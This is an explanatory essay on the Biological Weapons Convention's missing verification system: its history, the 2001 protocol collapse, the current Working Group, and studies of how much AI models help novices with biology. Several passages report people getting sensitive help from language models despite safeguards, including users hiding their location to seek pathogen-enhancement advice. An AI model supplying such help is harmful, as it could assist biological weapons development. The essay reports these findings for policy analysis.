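# Does the lack of verification make the Biological Weapons Convention unfit for AI-enabled biological risk?

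## What can the treaty do now if a state is suspected of cheating?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from having biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons in war, so states could still lawfully develop and stockpile them, and several governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation. In 2026 the BWC has 189 members, or states parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

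The treaty has never had inspectors or a system of verification, meaning an agreed procedure for gathering and judging evidence on whether states comply. This worries more people now that artificial intelligence is speeding up biological design and spreading expertise that once took years of training to acquire. Whether it makes the treaty unfit to deal with these risks depends partly on what a government can do under the current rules when it suspects another of cheating.

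### What the treaty bans

The legal scholar Barry de Vries sets out the treaty's core prohibition, Article I, in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026). States parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It doesn't list forbidden germs, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government could not justify keeping tonnes of it for peaceful purposes.

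Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, whether an agent is banned depends on its type, its quantity and the purpose someone has for it, so the ban does not go out of date as science advances. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, points out in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that it covers even pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. Article I does not mention the *use* of biological weapons, but the parties have since agreed at a Review Conference that it prohibits use as well. Review Conferences, where the parties assess the treaty, normally take place every five years.

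Purpose is hard to see because most of the relevant equipment, knowledge and research is dual use. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. Even a bomb can be ambiguous. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported on secret American projects, one of which, Clear Vision, involved building a germ bomblet on a Soviet model. The US government called the work defensive because its aim was to understand the threat. Some international lawyers replied that Article I bans munitions whatever the motive. An inspector could have confirmed that the bomblet existed but could not have settled whether the treaty allowed it.

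Quantity is not much easier to judge. A small seed culture can grow into a militarily useful amount in a short time, so a state does not need to keep a large stockpile that outsiders could find. It can also quickly destroy what it has before any visitors arrive.

Chemical weapons raise some of the same difficulties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, uses the same purpose test. But its parties must declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants, and inspectors visit sites to check the declarations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a standing body in The Hague, employs about 500 people to run the system. The BWC has no equivalent. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have created one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A Working Group that the parties set up in 2022 is still discussing what to do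 instead.

The treaty also binds only governments. No court can charge a private person under the BWC for making a toxin in a rented laboratory. Article IV addresses this indirectly by requiring each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent such activity on its territory. The United States, for example, did so through the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, which became law in 1990. Each state chooses its own measures, and the results vary a good deal.

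A separate UN Security Council decision, Resolution 1540 of 2004, requires all UN members to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. States' follow-through is patchy here too. According to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), 185 of 193 UN members filed the first report the resolution requires, but only 124 later added to it.

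### From private questions to the Security Council

If a government believes that another party is developing a biological weapon, Article V requires the two to consult. The accuser can ask questions privately and, if the answers do not satisfy it, request a formal consultative meeting open to all parties. The treaty's text does not describe such a meeting, but the parties worked out a procedure at the Review Conferences of 1986 and 1991. Both sides present their evidence and other states comment. The meeting has no investigators and cannot demand access to a laboratory. It works by consensus, so the accused state can block any conclusion against itself.

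States have used this procedure twice. Cuba used it first, in 1997, alleging that an American crop-spraying plane had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, over the island in October 1996. The United States denied it, and the two countries presented their cases at a consultative meeting in Geneva in August 1997. Twelve states then sent in written assessments. Nine found that the evidence did not support Cuba's claim, while China and Vietnam thought the evidence was inconclusive. The process ended without a vote or a definitive finding.

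Russia called the second meeting in 2022, months after it invaded Ukraine. It claimed that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine rejected the claim, and the meeting ended without consensus.

Russia then invoked Article VI, under which a party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council. The Council may open an investigation, and all parties must cooperate with it. Russia's draft resolution would have set up a commission of Council members to investigate the laboratories. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one failed, and no investigation followed. Russia's complaint is still the only one lodged under Article VI.

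These two cases support only limited conclusions, because the accusation in each was weak. The Council may have been right to turn Russia down, and de Vries calls the allegations false. But he points out that the lack of independent fact-finding also harms innocent states, because an accuser can keep repeating a false charge. Ukraine, for example, had no neutral inspectorate to call in.

Even a well-founded complaint could fail, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto an investigation of itself or a friendly state. Help for victims also depends on the Council. Article VII obliges parties to assist a state that asks for help, but only once the Council has decided that a violation has put that state in danger. No state has ever invoked the article.

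### When someone may have used a weapon

If someone is suspected of having *used* a biological weapon, governments can turn to the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which lies outside the BWC and avoids the Security Council veto. The General Assembly established it in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, any UN member can report an alleged attack to the Secretary-General, who may then send a team to establish the facts. The team can take samples, interview witnesses and send material to outside laboratories. The mechanism's best-known mission, to Syria in 2013, dealt with chemical weapons.

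UNODA describes the Mechanism as the only international means of investigating alleged biological attacks, but stresses that it is not a standing body. It consists largely of a list of people and laboratories that governments have offered to lend. UNODA's newsletter, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), reports that in July 2026 the list held 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories. These totals don't show how many could deploy at short notice. The three courses the newsletter describes for mid-2026 had places for 42 experts in total: 16 for basic training in Johannesburg, 15 for an online class on shipping infectious samples and 11 for a field safety course in Thailand. Canada, Britain, Spain and a German public health institute voluntarily funded much of this training.

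Investigators of a suspected biological attack would also first have to work out whether the outbreak was deliberate, since a deliberate outbreak can look like a natural one. Chemical investigators usually don't have this problem. The Mechanism's mandate also covers only the use of weapons, so the Secretary-General has no authority to send anyone if a state is secretly developing a weapon but has not released it.

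The Soviet Union shows why this limit matters so much. It was one of the treaty's three official custodians, and it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party. At about the time it signed, it greatly expanded the programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At its height, the programme employed up to 65,000 people in several hundred facilities. It made weapons from the agents of smallpox, plague and anthrax, among others.

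In 1979, anthrax killed at least 65 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory, as President Boris Yeltsin later acknowledged, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years. Such an accident would still fall outside the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which covers only the alleged use of weapons.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Their leaders raised it privately with leaders in Moscow. No state called a formal consultative meeting or complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to mutual visits, which yielded evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991. But David Kelly, a British weapons expert who took part, judged that the arrangement ultimately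 failed because Russia never fully accounted for the programme it had inherited. In 2021 the US State Department assessed that Russia still had an offensive programme.

### The secretariat and the yearly reports

When no state is being accused of cheating, the treaty depends on a very small office, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The parties created it at the 2006 Review Conference, within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. It organises meetings, encourages more states to join, helps governments that want to write national laws, matches offers of assistance with requests, and collects the parties' yearly reports. It has no authority to inspect anything or judge whether a state complies. Its starting budget is often said to have been smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The parties fund the unit themselves and sometimes pay late, and unpaid contributions cut short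 their annual meeting in 2018.

Some accounts give the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) three staff and others four. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports that the 2022 Review Conference raised the number from three to four. The conference approved the extra post only for 2023 to 2027, so the post still exists, and the Review Conference due in 2027 will have to decide whether to keep it. The office can also have slightly more people than this. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five ISU officers and an intern who served at that December's meeting. Individual donors may fund the fifth officer, but the list doesn't show how any of them are funded.

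The yearly reports go by the name of confidence-building measures (CBMs). The parties agreed on them in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and by 15 April each year every party should send in six forms about the previous year. These ask for:

- research centres and laboratories, and the national biodefence programme
- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events that toxins cause
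- policy on publishing research results
- laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive programmes
- vaccine production facilities

A government that reads a rival's reports over several years might notice a new high-security laboratory, or an outbreak that local newspapers covered but the form omitted. It could then ask about these under Article V, but it could not go much further. The ISU's chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates in August 2025 that CBMs are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Each state writes its own report, and no one checks it. When the American bomblet project came to light in 2001, the United States had not included it on its forms. The study *BWC confidence building measures* concludes that the reports have made no meaningful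 difference to confidence in compliance, because of low participation and doubts about how complete and accurate they are.

Participation, at least, is improving. States submitted 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to Guthrie's *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025). The BWC Implementation Support Unit had already received 108 by 12 September 2025. Participation looks less consistent over a longer period. Using the unit's data from mid-2025, Smith and colleagues found that 136 of the 189 parties had filed at least once since 2020, but only 60 had filed every year. Another 18 had filed only before 2020, and the remaining 35 had never filed.

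Smith and colleagues attribute missing reports more to lack of capacity, paperwork and staff turnover than to political resistance, and think a missing report is usually not a sign that a state has something to hide. The official who fills in the forms often has to collect facts from the health, agriculture, science and defence ministries without any legal power to demand them. Feakes's figures fit this explanation. Since 2022 his office has trained 1,888 people from 145 states parties, and the number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Training would probably have had little effect on governments that were refusing on principle. None of this shows that the reports states do file are honest, because a state with a secret programme and a competent civil service can still file on time every year.

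Journalists, scientists and the general public can do little checking of their own, because most of the reports are closed to them. Each state party decides whether to publish its report or restrict it to other states parties, which can read it with a password. By mid-August 2025 the unit had received 102 reports for that year, and 65 per cent of them were restricted. That left about 36 open reports, so the public could read a current report from roughly a fifth of the membership.

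The states that do have the password make little use of it. At a workshop in Geneva in late 2024, the ISU polled about 60 of the national officials who handle BWC business. According to the United Nations transcript, 29 per cent said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and 7 per cent read them regularly.

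## Why have attempts to add verification stalled?

Governments began trying in 1991 to add something stronger than the convention's unchecked reports. After the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, they did not put verification back on their agenda for two decades.

### What the experts found

The Review Conference of September 1991 asked a group of government experts, soon known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", leaving political questions for later. The experts looked for measures that could show whether a state was breaking Article I. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador, chaired their four sessions in Geneva in 1992 and 1993.

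The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) sets out the criteria the experts used to assess each verification measure. They asked how much information it would provide and what it would miss, whether it could tell banned from permitted work, and whether it could settle doubts about compliance. They also considered the staff, equipment and money it would need, its legal and safety implications, and its effects on research, industry and commercial secrets.

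They assessed 21 measures. Officials could carry out some of them without entering a facility, by following a country's scientific publications and laws, collecting data on transfers of materials, studying its declarations, or watching sites from satellites and aircraft. On site, inspectors could interview staff, look for key equipment, audit records, take samples and conduct medical examinations. They could also leave instruments or people to monitor a site continuously.

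The experts agreed that no single measure could conclusively distinguish banned work from permitted work. A satellite image of a fermentation plant, for instance, doesn't show what is growing inside. Combinations looked more promising. The group assessed five as examples, including one that added satellite images and visual inspections to declarations and information shared between governments. Some combinations could reveal more than the same measures used separately, but others could make the measures' weaknesses worse. The group concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the treaty.

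Designing a verification system was outside the experts' mandate, and they did not claim that one would catch a determined cheat. They also noted that many of the measures would depend on agreed lists of agents, which would be difficult to draw up. Such lists also fit poorly with the treaty, which bans agents according to their purpose.

The group had some practical evidence about trade secrets, which later became a major issue. Canada and the Netherlands had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine facility, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. But these were friendly exercises, and a company might have more to fear from inspectors from a competitor's country.

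According to Guthrie in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), no one has since examined the technical side of verifying the treaty as thoroughly. The most recent full assessment is therefore older than CRISPR gene editing and far older than any current AI model.

### How the draft protocol would have worked

The parties held a special conference in September 1994 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Delegates welcomed it, according to the BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), and set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group. Under its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, the group was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" and to put them, "as appropriate", in a legally binding instrument. Both governments that wanted inspections and those that had doubts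 about them could agree to this wording. The measures were supposed to cover all relevant facilities and be reliable, but also to be cheap and as unintrusive as possible, which would have been hard to achieve all at once.

The talks began in 1995 and moved slowly. Negotiators put square brackets around any words they had not agreed on. In a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), one sentence about declarations had brackets around the 60-day deadline, the future organisation that would receive the declarations, and the word "verification". By 2001 the draft had grown to 343 pages and still contained many brackets. Tóth, who chaired these talks too, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

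Under this draft protocol, each state would first have declared certain activities and facilities to a new international organisation. These included biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and sites working with listed agents and toxins. Much of this overlapped with the yearly confidence-building measures, but the declarations would have been legally binding and subject to checks.

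The organisation's staff would then have chosen declared facilities at random for short "transparency visits", which would not have required any suspicion of wrongdoing. These visits would have been useful mainly because they gave governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate. If a state could not settle a question about its declaration by correspondence or consultation, a clarification visit could have followed. States could also have invited staff to help with their paperwork.

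A state with serious suspicions could have requested a field investigation if it thought someone had used a biological weapon, or a facility investigation if it suspected a particular site, including an undeclared one. The request would have gone to an executive council of member states, and a facility investigation would have needed the support of a majority of those voting. This was a higher bar than in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where one state's request to inspect another goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Still, no single country could have vetoed an investigation, unlike in the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can.

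The proposed body would have had a permanent technical staff, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does. Delegates had already nicknamed the proposed body the OPBW.

### Why the United States rejected it

On 23 July 2001, the Ad Hoc Group opened its last session before that year's Review Conference. Over the first two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision, according to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not accept the text, even with changes.

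Mahley's main objection, in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the protocol would not catch cheats. He argued that negotiators had copied a model that worked for chemical weapons but could not work for biological ones. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which are recognisable because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can visit all of these plants regularly, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that the number changed frequently.

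The protocol would have required states to declare only some of these facilities, and staff would have visited only a sample of those. Visits would have been concentrated where there was the most biological activity, so most would have taken place in countries that Mahley thought least likely to cheat. American officials also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information.

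Mahley also thought the protocol would do harm. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and detailed declarations could have shown an enemy where its defences were weak. Narrower declarations would have protected these secrets, but they would have let a cheating country hide work in facilities it had no duty to declare. Companies also had secrets to protect, since a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market and its equipment layout can reveal why it is efficient. A company could refuse to show inspectors such things, but refusing might look suspicious.

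Countries also disagreed over export controls. The United States belongs to the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate controls on exports that could help make chemical and biological weapons. Some developing countries saw such controls as a breach of Article X of the BWC, which promises the "fullest possible exchange" of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Mahley quoted a demand from that same week that states joining the protocol dissolve any parallel export control regimes. He called attempts to weaken existing controls "flatly unacceptable" and also doubted that the US Senate would ratify the text.

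The protocol's defenders thought he was judging it by the wrong standard. Pearson and colleagues, three British academics, described it as one strand in a "web of deterrence" that also included export controls, protection against disease and the threat of a firm international response. Together, these were supposed to convince a government that a biological weapon was not worth the risk. On this view, declarations and visits did enough if they made a secret programme harder to run and let states clear up doubts before they turned into accusations, even if inspectors did not prove that a country was innocent.

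Some Americans agreed, including James Leonard, a former US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. Leonard had appeared beside Mahley at a congressional hearing two weeks earlier. He admitted that the protocol had clear flaws but said that completing it would improve American security, according to the published text of Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

Mahley's numbers strongly support the conclusion that routine visits could never have confirmed that a country had no weapons programme. They are weaker evidence that the protocol would not have deterred anyone, because his point about sampling applies to the random visits, whereas an investigation could have gone straight to a suspect site. A government would have needed good intelligence about which site to name, and enough votes on the council. But a state planning a secret programme would have had to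 take the possibility of such an investigation into account, which it does not have to do under the existing treaty.

Mahley's argument about biodefence can also be used against the United States. The compromise text included several protections that the United States had demanded, so American pressure was partly responsible for the gaps he criticised. The American bomblet project was also the sort of work that other governments would have wanted declared.

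### Would the protocol have passed without the American rejection?

It is not clear that the other states would have reached agreement. Those that supported the text as a basis for a decision had not necessarily accepted every article, and the demands over export controls were still unresolved. Some critics of the talks argued that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because certain states were refusing to agree until they got their way. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who now chairs the Working Group, was a delegate in Geneva at the time and has since recalled that states were still far apart on many fundamental issues.

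Several governments, however, wanted to finish the protocol. India's representative hoped that the session would conclude it, as he said in his *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (2001), delivered on the same day as Mahley's speech. The European Union publicly regretted the American decision (Agence Europe, *Union regrets United States' rejection of draft protocol on biological weapons*, 2001).

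The talks collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. A number of delegations wanted to carry on without the United States, but the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one determined opponent could stop the talks.

At the Review Conference that December, the United States went further and proposed on the last day that the parties end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other delegations objected, and the conference adjourned for a year to avoid failing outright. When it resumed in November 2002, the parties settled for a programme of annual meetings on less contentious subjects, such as national laws and disease surveillance. The group has not met since.

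### What the Working Group is trying to agree

The 2022 Review Conference gave the Working Group seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification. The others include scientific developments, national laws and international cooperation. The parties gave the group 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025.

The group's draft report proposes that the 2027 Review Conference set up another body, an open-ended working group on compliance and verification, to study what a verification system might involve. The current group is not negotiating such a system. CBW Events reported in August 2025 that the new body might meet for 20 days a year, at an estimated annual cost of $600,000. That is about 30 per cent of the treaty's current budget. The new body's findings would go to the Review Conference due in 2032, and Guthrie hopes that substantive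 negotiations would follow. Even on this optimistic timetable, inspectors would be unlikely to start work before the late 2030s.

According to CBW Events, there was clear agreement by February 2026 that this new body should exist. States still disagreed about what it should discuss, and especially about whether verification had to be legally binding. The 2022 conference had used the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" to avoid settling the matter. Some delegations argue that verification cannot work unless it is binding. Others think a binding core could be combined with voluntary measures. In November 2025, China called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in August 2026, although President Trump had proposed an AI verification system only months earlier.

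States also disagree about which promises to verify. In February 2026 the United States proposed to limit the discussion to Article I and Article II, which requires states to destroy any biological weapons they have. Many delegations objected. Some pointed out that the treaty contains other prohibitions, such as the ban on helping anyone else acquire these weapons. Others wanted to include Article X, which would allow the new body to examine whether richer countries were sharing technology as they had promised. Including it would reopen the argument over export controls that divided the negotiators in 2001.

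More fundamentally, the parties don't agree on what verification is. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2024), asked experts from Canada, India, Russia and the United States, and their answers varied. The Russian expert, Anastasia Malygina, defined it as a set of methods that states have agreed on by consensus, and distinguished it from measures that merely increase transparency. By that definition, a package of voluntary visits and reports would not count as verification.

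### How consensus lets a few states stop the rest

The Working Group, too, can adopt its report only by consensus. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but a few have slowed it down. In late 2024 Russia halted a plan for a special conference in 2025 that would have set up two new bodies, one to advise on science and the other to promote cooperation. Iran, which used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences, insists that the group treat all its topics equally.

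In December 2025 the group met for what many delegates hoped would be its last session. It ran out of time on page 21 of a 29-page draft, with about half of the text agreed. Iran kept proposing amendments that no other state supported, and Russia spoke more often than anyone else. Guthrie, who was in the room, could not tell whether the Russians were trying to improve the report or use up the time. Meyer told delegates that "consensus here is not a veto" and tried to speed things up by dropping any amendment that had only one supporter.

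The annual meeting of all the parties opened the following Monday and closed the same day. Russia objected to the arrangements for observers, as it had in 2023 and 2024, so the meeting could not adopt its rules of procedure and therefore could not discuss anything of substance. Delegations submitted their statements in writing instead.

The Working Group made more progress in 2026. At its February session, the share of text that states had provisionally agreed rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent. By the end of the August session it had reached 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A Dutch diplomat also found wording, based on Article I, that settled most of the dispute over what the new verification body would discuss.

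These percentages make the report look closer to completion than it is. States can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole document fails, and Meyer had set aside some of the hardest questions to let the rest move forward. These included economic sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting, and whether the new bodies would have to work by consensus. Several states fear that a consensus rule would carry the present deadlock into the new bodies. The United States was also an obstacle in August, alongside Russia and Iran. It alone opposed letting donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union, help pay for cooperation projects.

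Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, still expected a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to another forum. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but its ban is narrower, so it would be a poor basis for checking whether a state is secretly developing weapons.

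The Working Group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to resolve the remaining issues. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. If the group adopts its report, the recommendations will go to the 2027 Review Conference, where delegations can reopen the text and any one of them can again block it.

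## Does AI turn the lack of verification into a fatal weakness?

The BWC has gone without inspectors for half a century, so AI can make their absence fatal only if it changes the problem. People who think it does usually argue that biotechnology now changes faster than diplomats can respond, that small groups may gain skills that once required a state programme, or that a weapons effort may leave less to inspect.

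### Technology moves faster than the treaty

Guterres told the Working Group in December that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The parties review the treaty every five years and decide by consensus, while AI developers release new models every few months. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

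The ban suits AI-designed pathogens better than a list of forbidden germs would. In *The INTENT Framework*, a paper published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue that the general purpose criterion already covers pathogens designed with AI, which are still biological agents.

Bijl and her co-authors admit, however, that the broad definition leaves states room to disagree about what the treaty covers. When Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, for instance, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the treaty did not cover insects. Bijl and her co-authors also call the difficulty of proving intent, and the resulting lack of verification, the treaty's "critical weakness".

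James Giordano, who directs a centre on disruptive technology at the US National Defense University, does not think the treaty is obsolete. But in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), he asks when high-throughput gene editing or automated fermentation stops being peaceful research and becomes preparation for a weapon. The treaty gives governments a test for this but does not appoint anyone to apply it. AI models make the problem harder, because a model that can design pathogens is not itself an agent or a toxin, so a state could probably own one without breaking Article I.

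Giordano proposes an annex to the treaty, which the parties would update regularly, with a shared vocabulary for new techniques and agreed signs of suspicious activity. The Working Group is considering a more modest draft that would create a permanent body to assess new science. Guterres pointed out that the treaty has no such body, The Brussels Times reported. Delegates made progress in August on how often it would report, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The body could warn governments about a new technique years before the next Review Conference, but they would still need consensus to act.

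Speed is therefore a good reason to want better scientific advice, but a weaker reason to want inspectors, because inspection rules would also become outdated. The 2001 draft protocol relied partly on lists of agents, and a list from 2001 would not include a pathogen designed in 2026.

### How much AI helps people without training

The treaty binds states, but AI may make individuals and small groups more dangerous. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard Belfer Center report, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making capabilities that only state programmes used to have "increasingly available to new actors". Giordano likewise warns that non-state groups can now assemble the pieces of such a capability across borders.

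How serious this is depends on how much AI helps. Researchers call this help "uplift" and usually measure it by comparing people given AI with people given only the internet. The first such tests found little uplift. Chan and colleagues describe two from 2024. An OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain, and in an exercise by the research organisation RAND, AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans.

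Later models did better on work that people can do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices who could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts, who worked without it. This comparison is rough, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

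There is similar evidence about planning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. In a later trial, it measured a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The two trials had different designs, so the difference in results can't be attributed to model progress alone. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds write significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have access to a leading AI model.

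A plan still has to work in a laboratory, and the best evidence suggests that AI gives novices little help there. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus, using a harmless one. Half had AI models with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

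AI may still have helped people in the trial. Those with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But so few people finished that the plausible range ran from a moderate loss (0.74 times) to a large gain (2.62 times).

One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that a chatbot cannot easily put into words. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), found another cause in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that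 only 29 had actually used the right materials and method, and that the AI had often given bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift, although some of those who received bad advice would probably have failed anyway.

Newer trials with human participants are not necessarily more informative. In November, the developer of an AI model called Beam published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test of whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result, and the participants did not have to carry out their plans.

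Experts interpret this evidence very differently. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), based on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience, that inexperience does little to prevent misuse, because the simplest kinds require only basic skills.

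Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University who wrote about the dispute for Centrum Balticum, is more cautious. She accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development but thinks the possibility "remains distant", and she stresses how much practical know-how mattered in past programmes. In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), Arnold and Mauroni go further and complain that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on defences against AI-enabled attacks, falls between these positions. She told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that AI's biological capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

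Some of the disagreement is about what the tests measure. Stephen Turner, in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), examines the gap between test results and an estimate of real-world risk. A high score on a biology exam does not show that someone could make a pathogen, and even a successful laboratory trial would not show that they could make a weapon from it. The trials make it likely that more people can now plan something dangerous, but it is much less certain that more people can carry it out. Results from mid-2025 models are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

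### What could stop a small group

Even if the pessimists are right about small groups, inspectors would have little chance of finding one. The routine visits in the 2001 draft protocol would have covered only declared facilities, not a rented room. Investigators could have gone to an undeclared site, but only after a government had learned of it, and by then the local police could have gone there themselves. The lack of inspectors therefore cannot be the reason this risk remains.

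Other controls are much closer to the problem, including national laws, which Article IV already requires, and the screening of DNA orders. Researchers often buy synthetic DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Chan and colleagues regard DNA synthesis as a natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

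Screening has gaps. Most systems look for similarity to known threats, and some missed dangerous proteins that researchers had redesigned with AI tools. The researchers reported the weakness privately, and revised software caught many more of the redesigned versions. Laboratory machines that make DNA on the spot are another gap, because their owners don't have to order DNA from anyone.

AI companies can also refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and restrict who can use their most capable models. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). The users were scientists, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), so AI was not turning beginners into experts. Gounder also stresses that Anthropic blocked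 them voluntarily. Treaty inspectors could not have seen these conversations.

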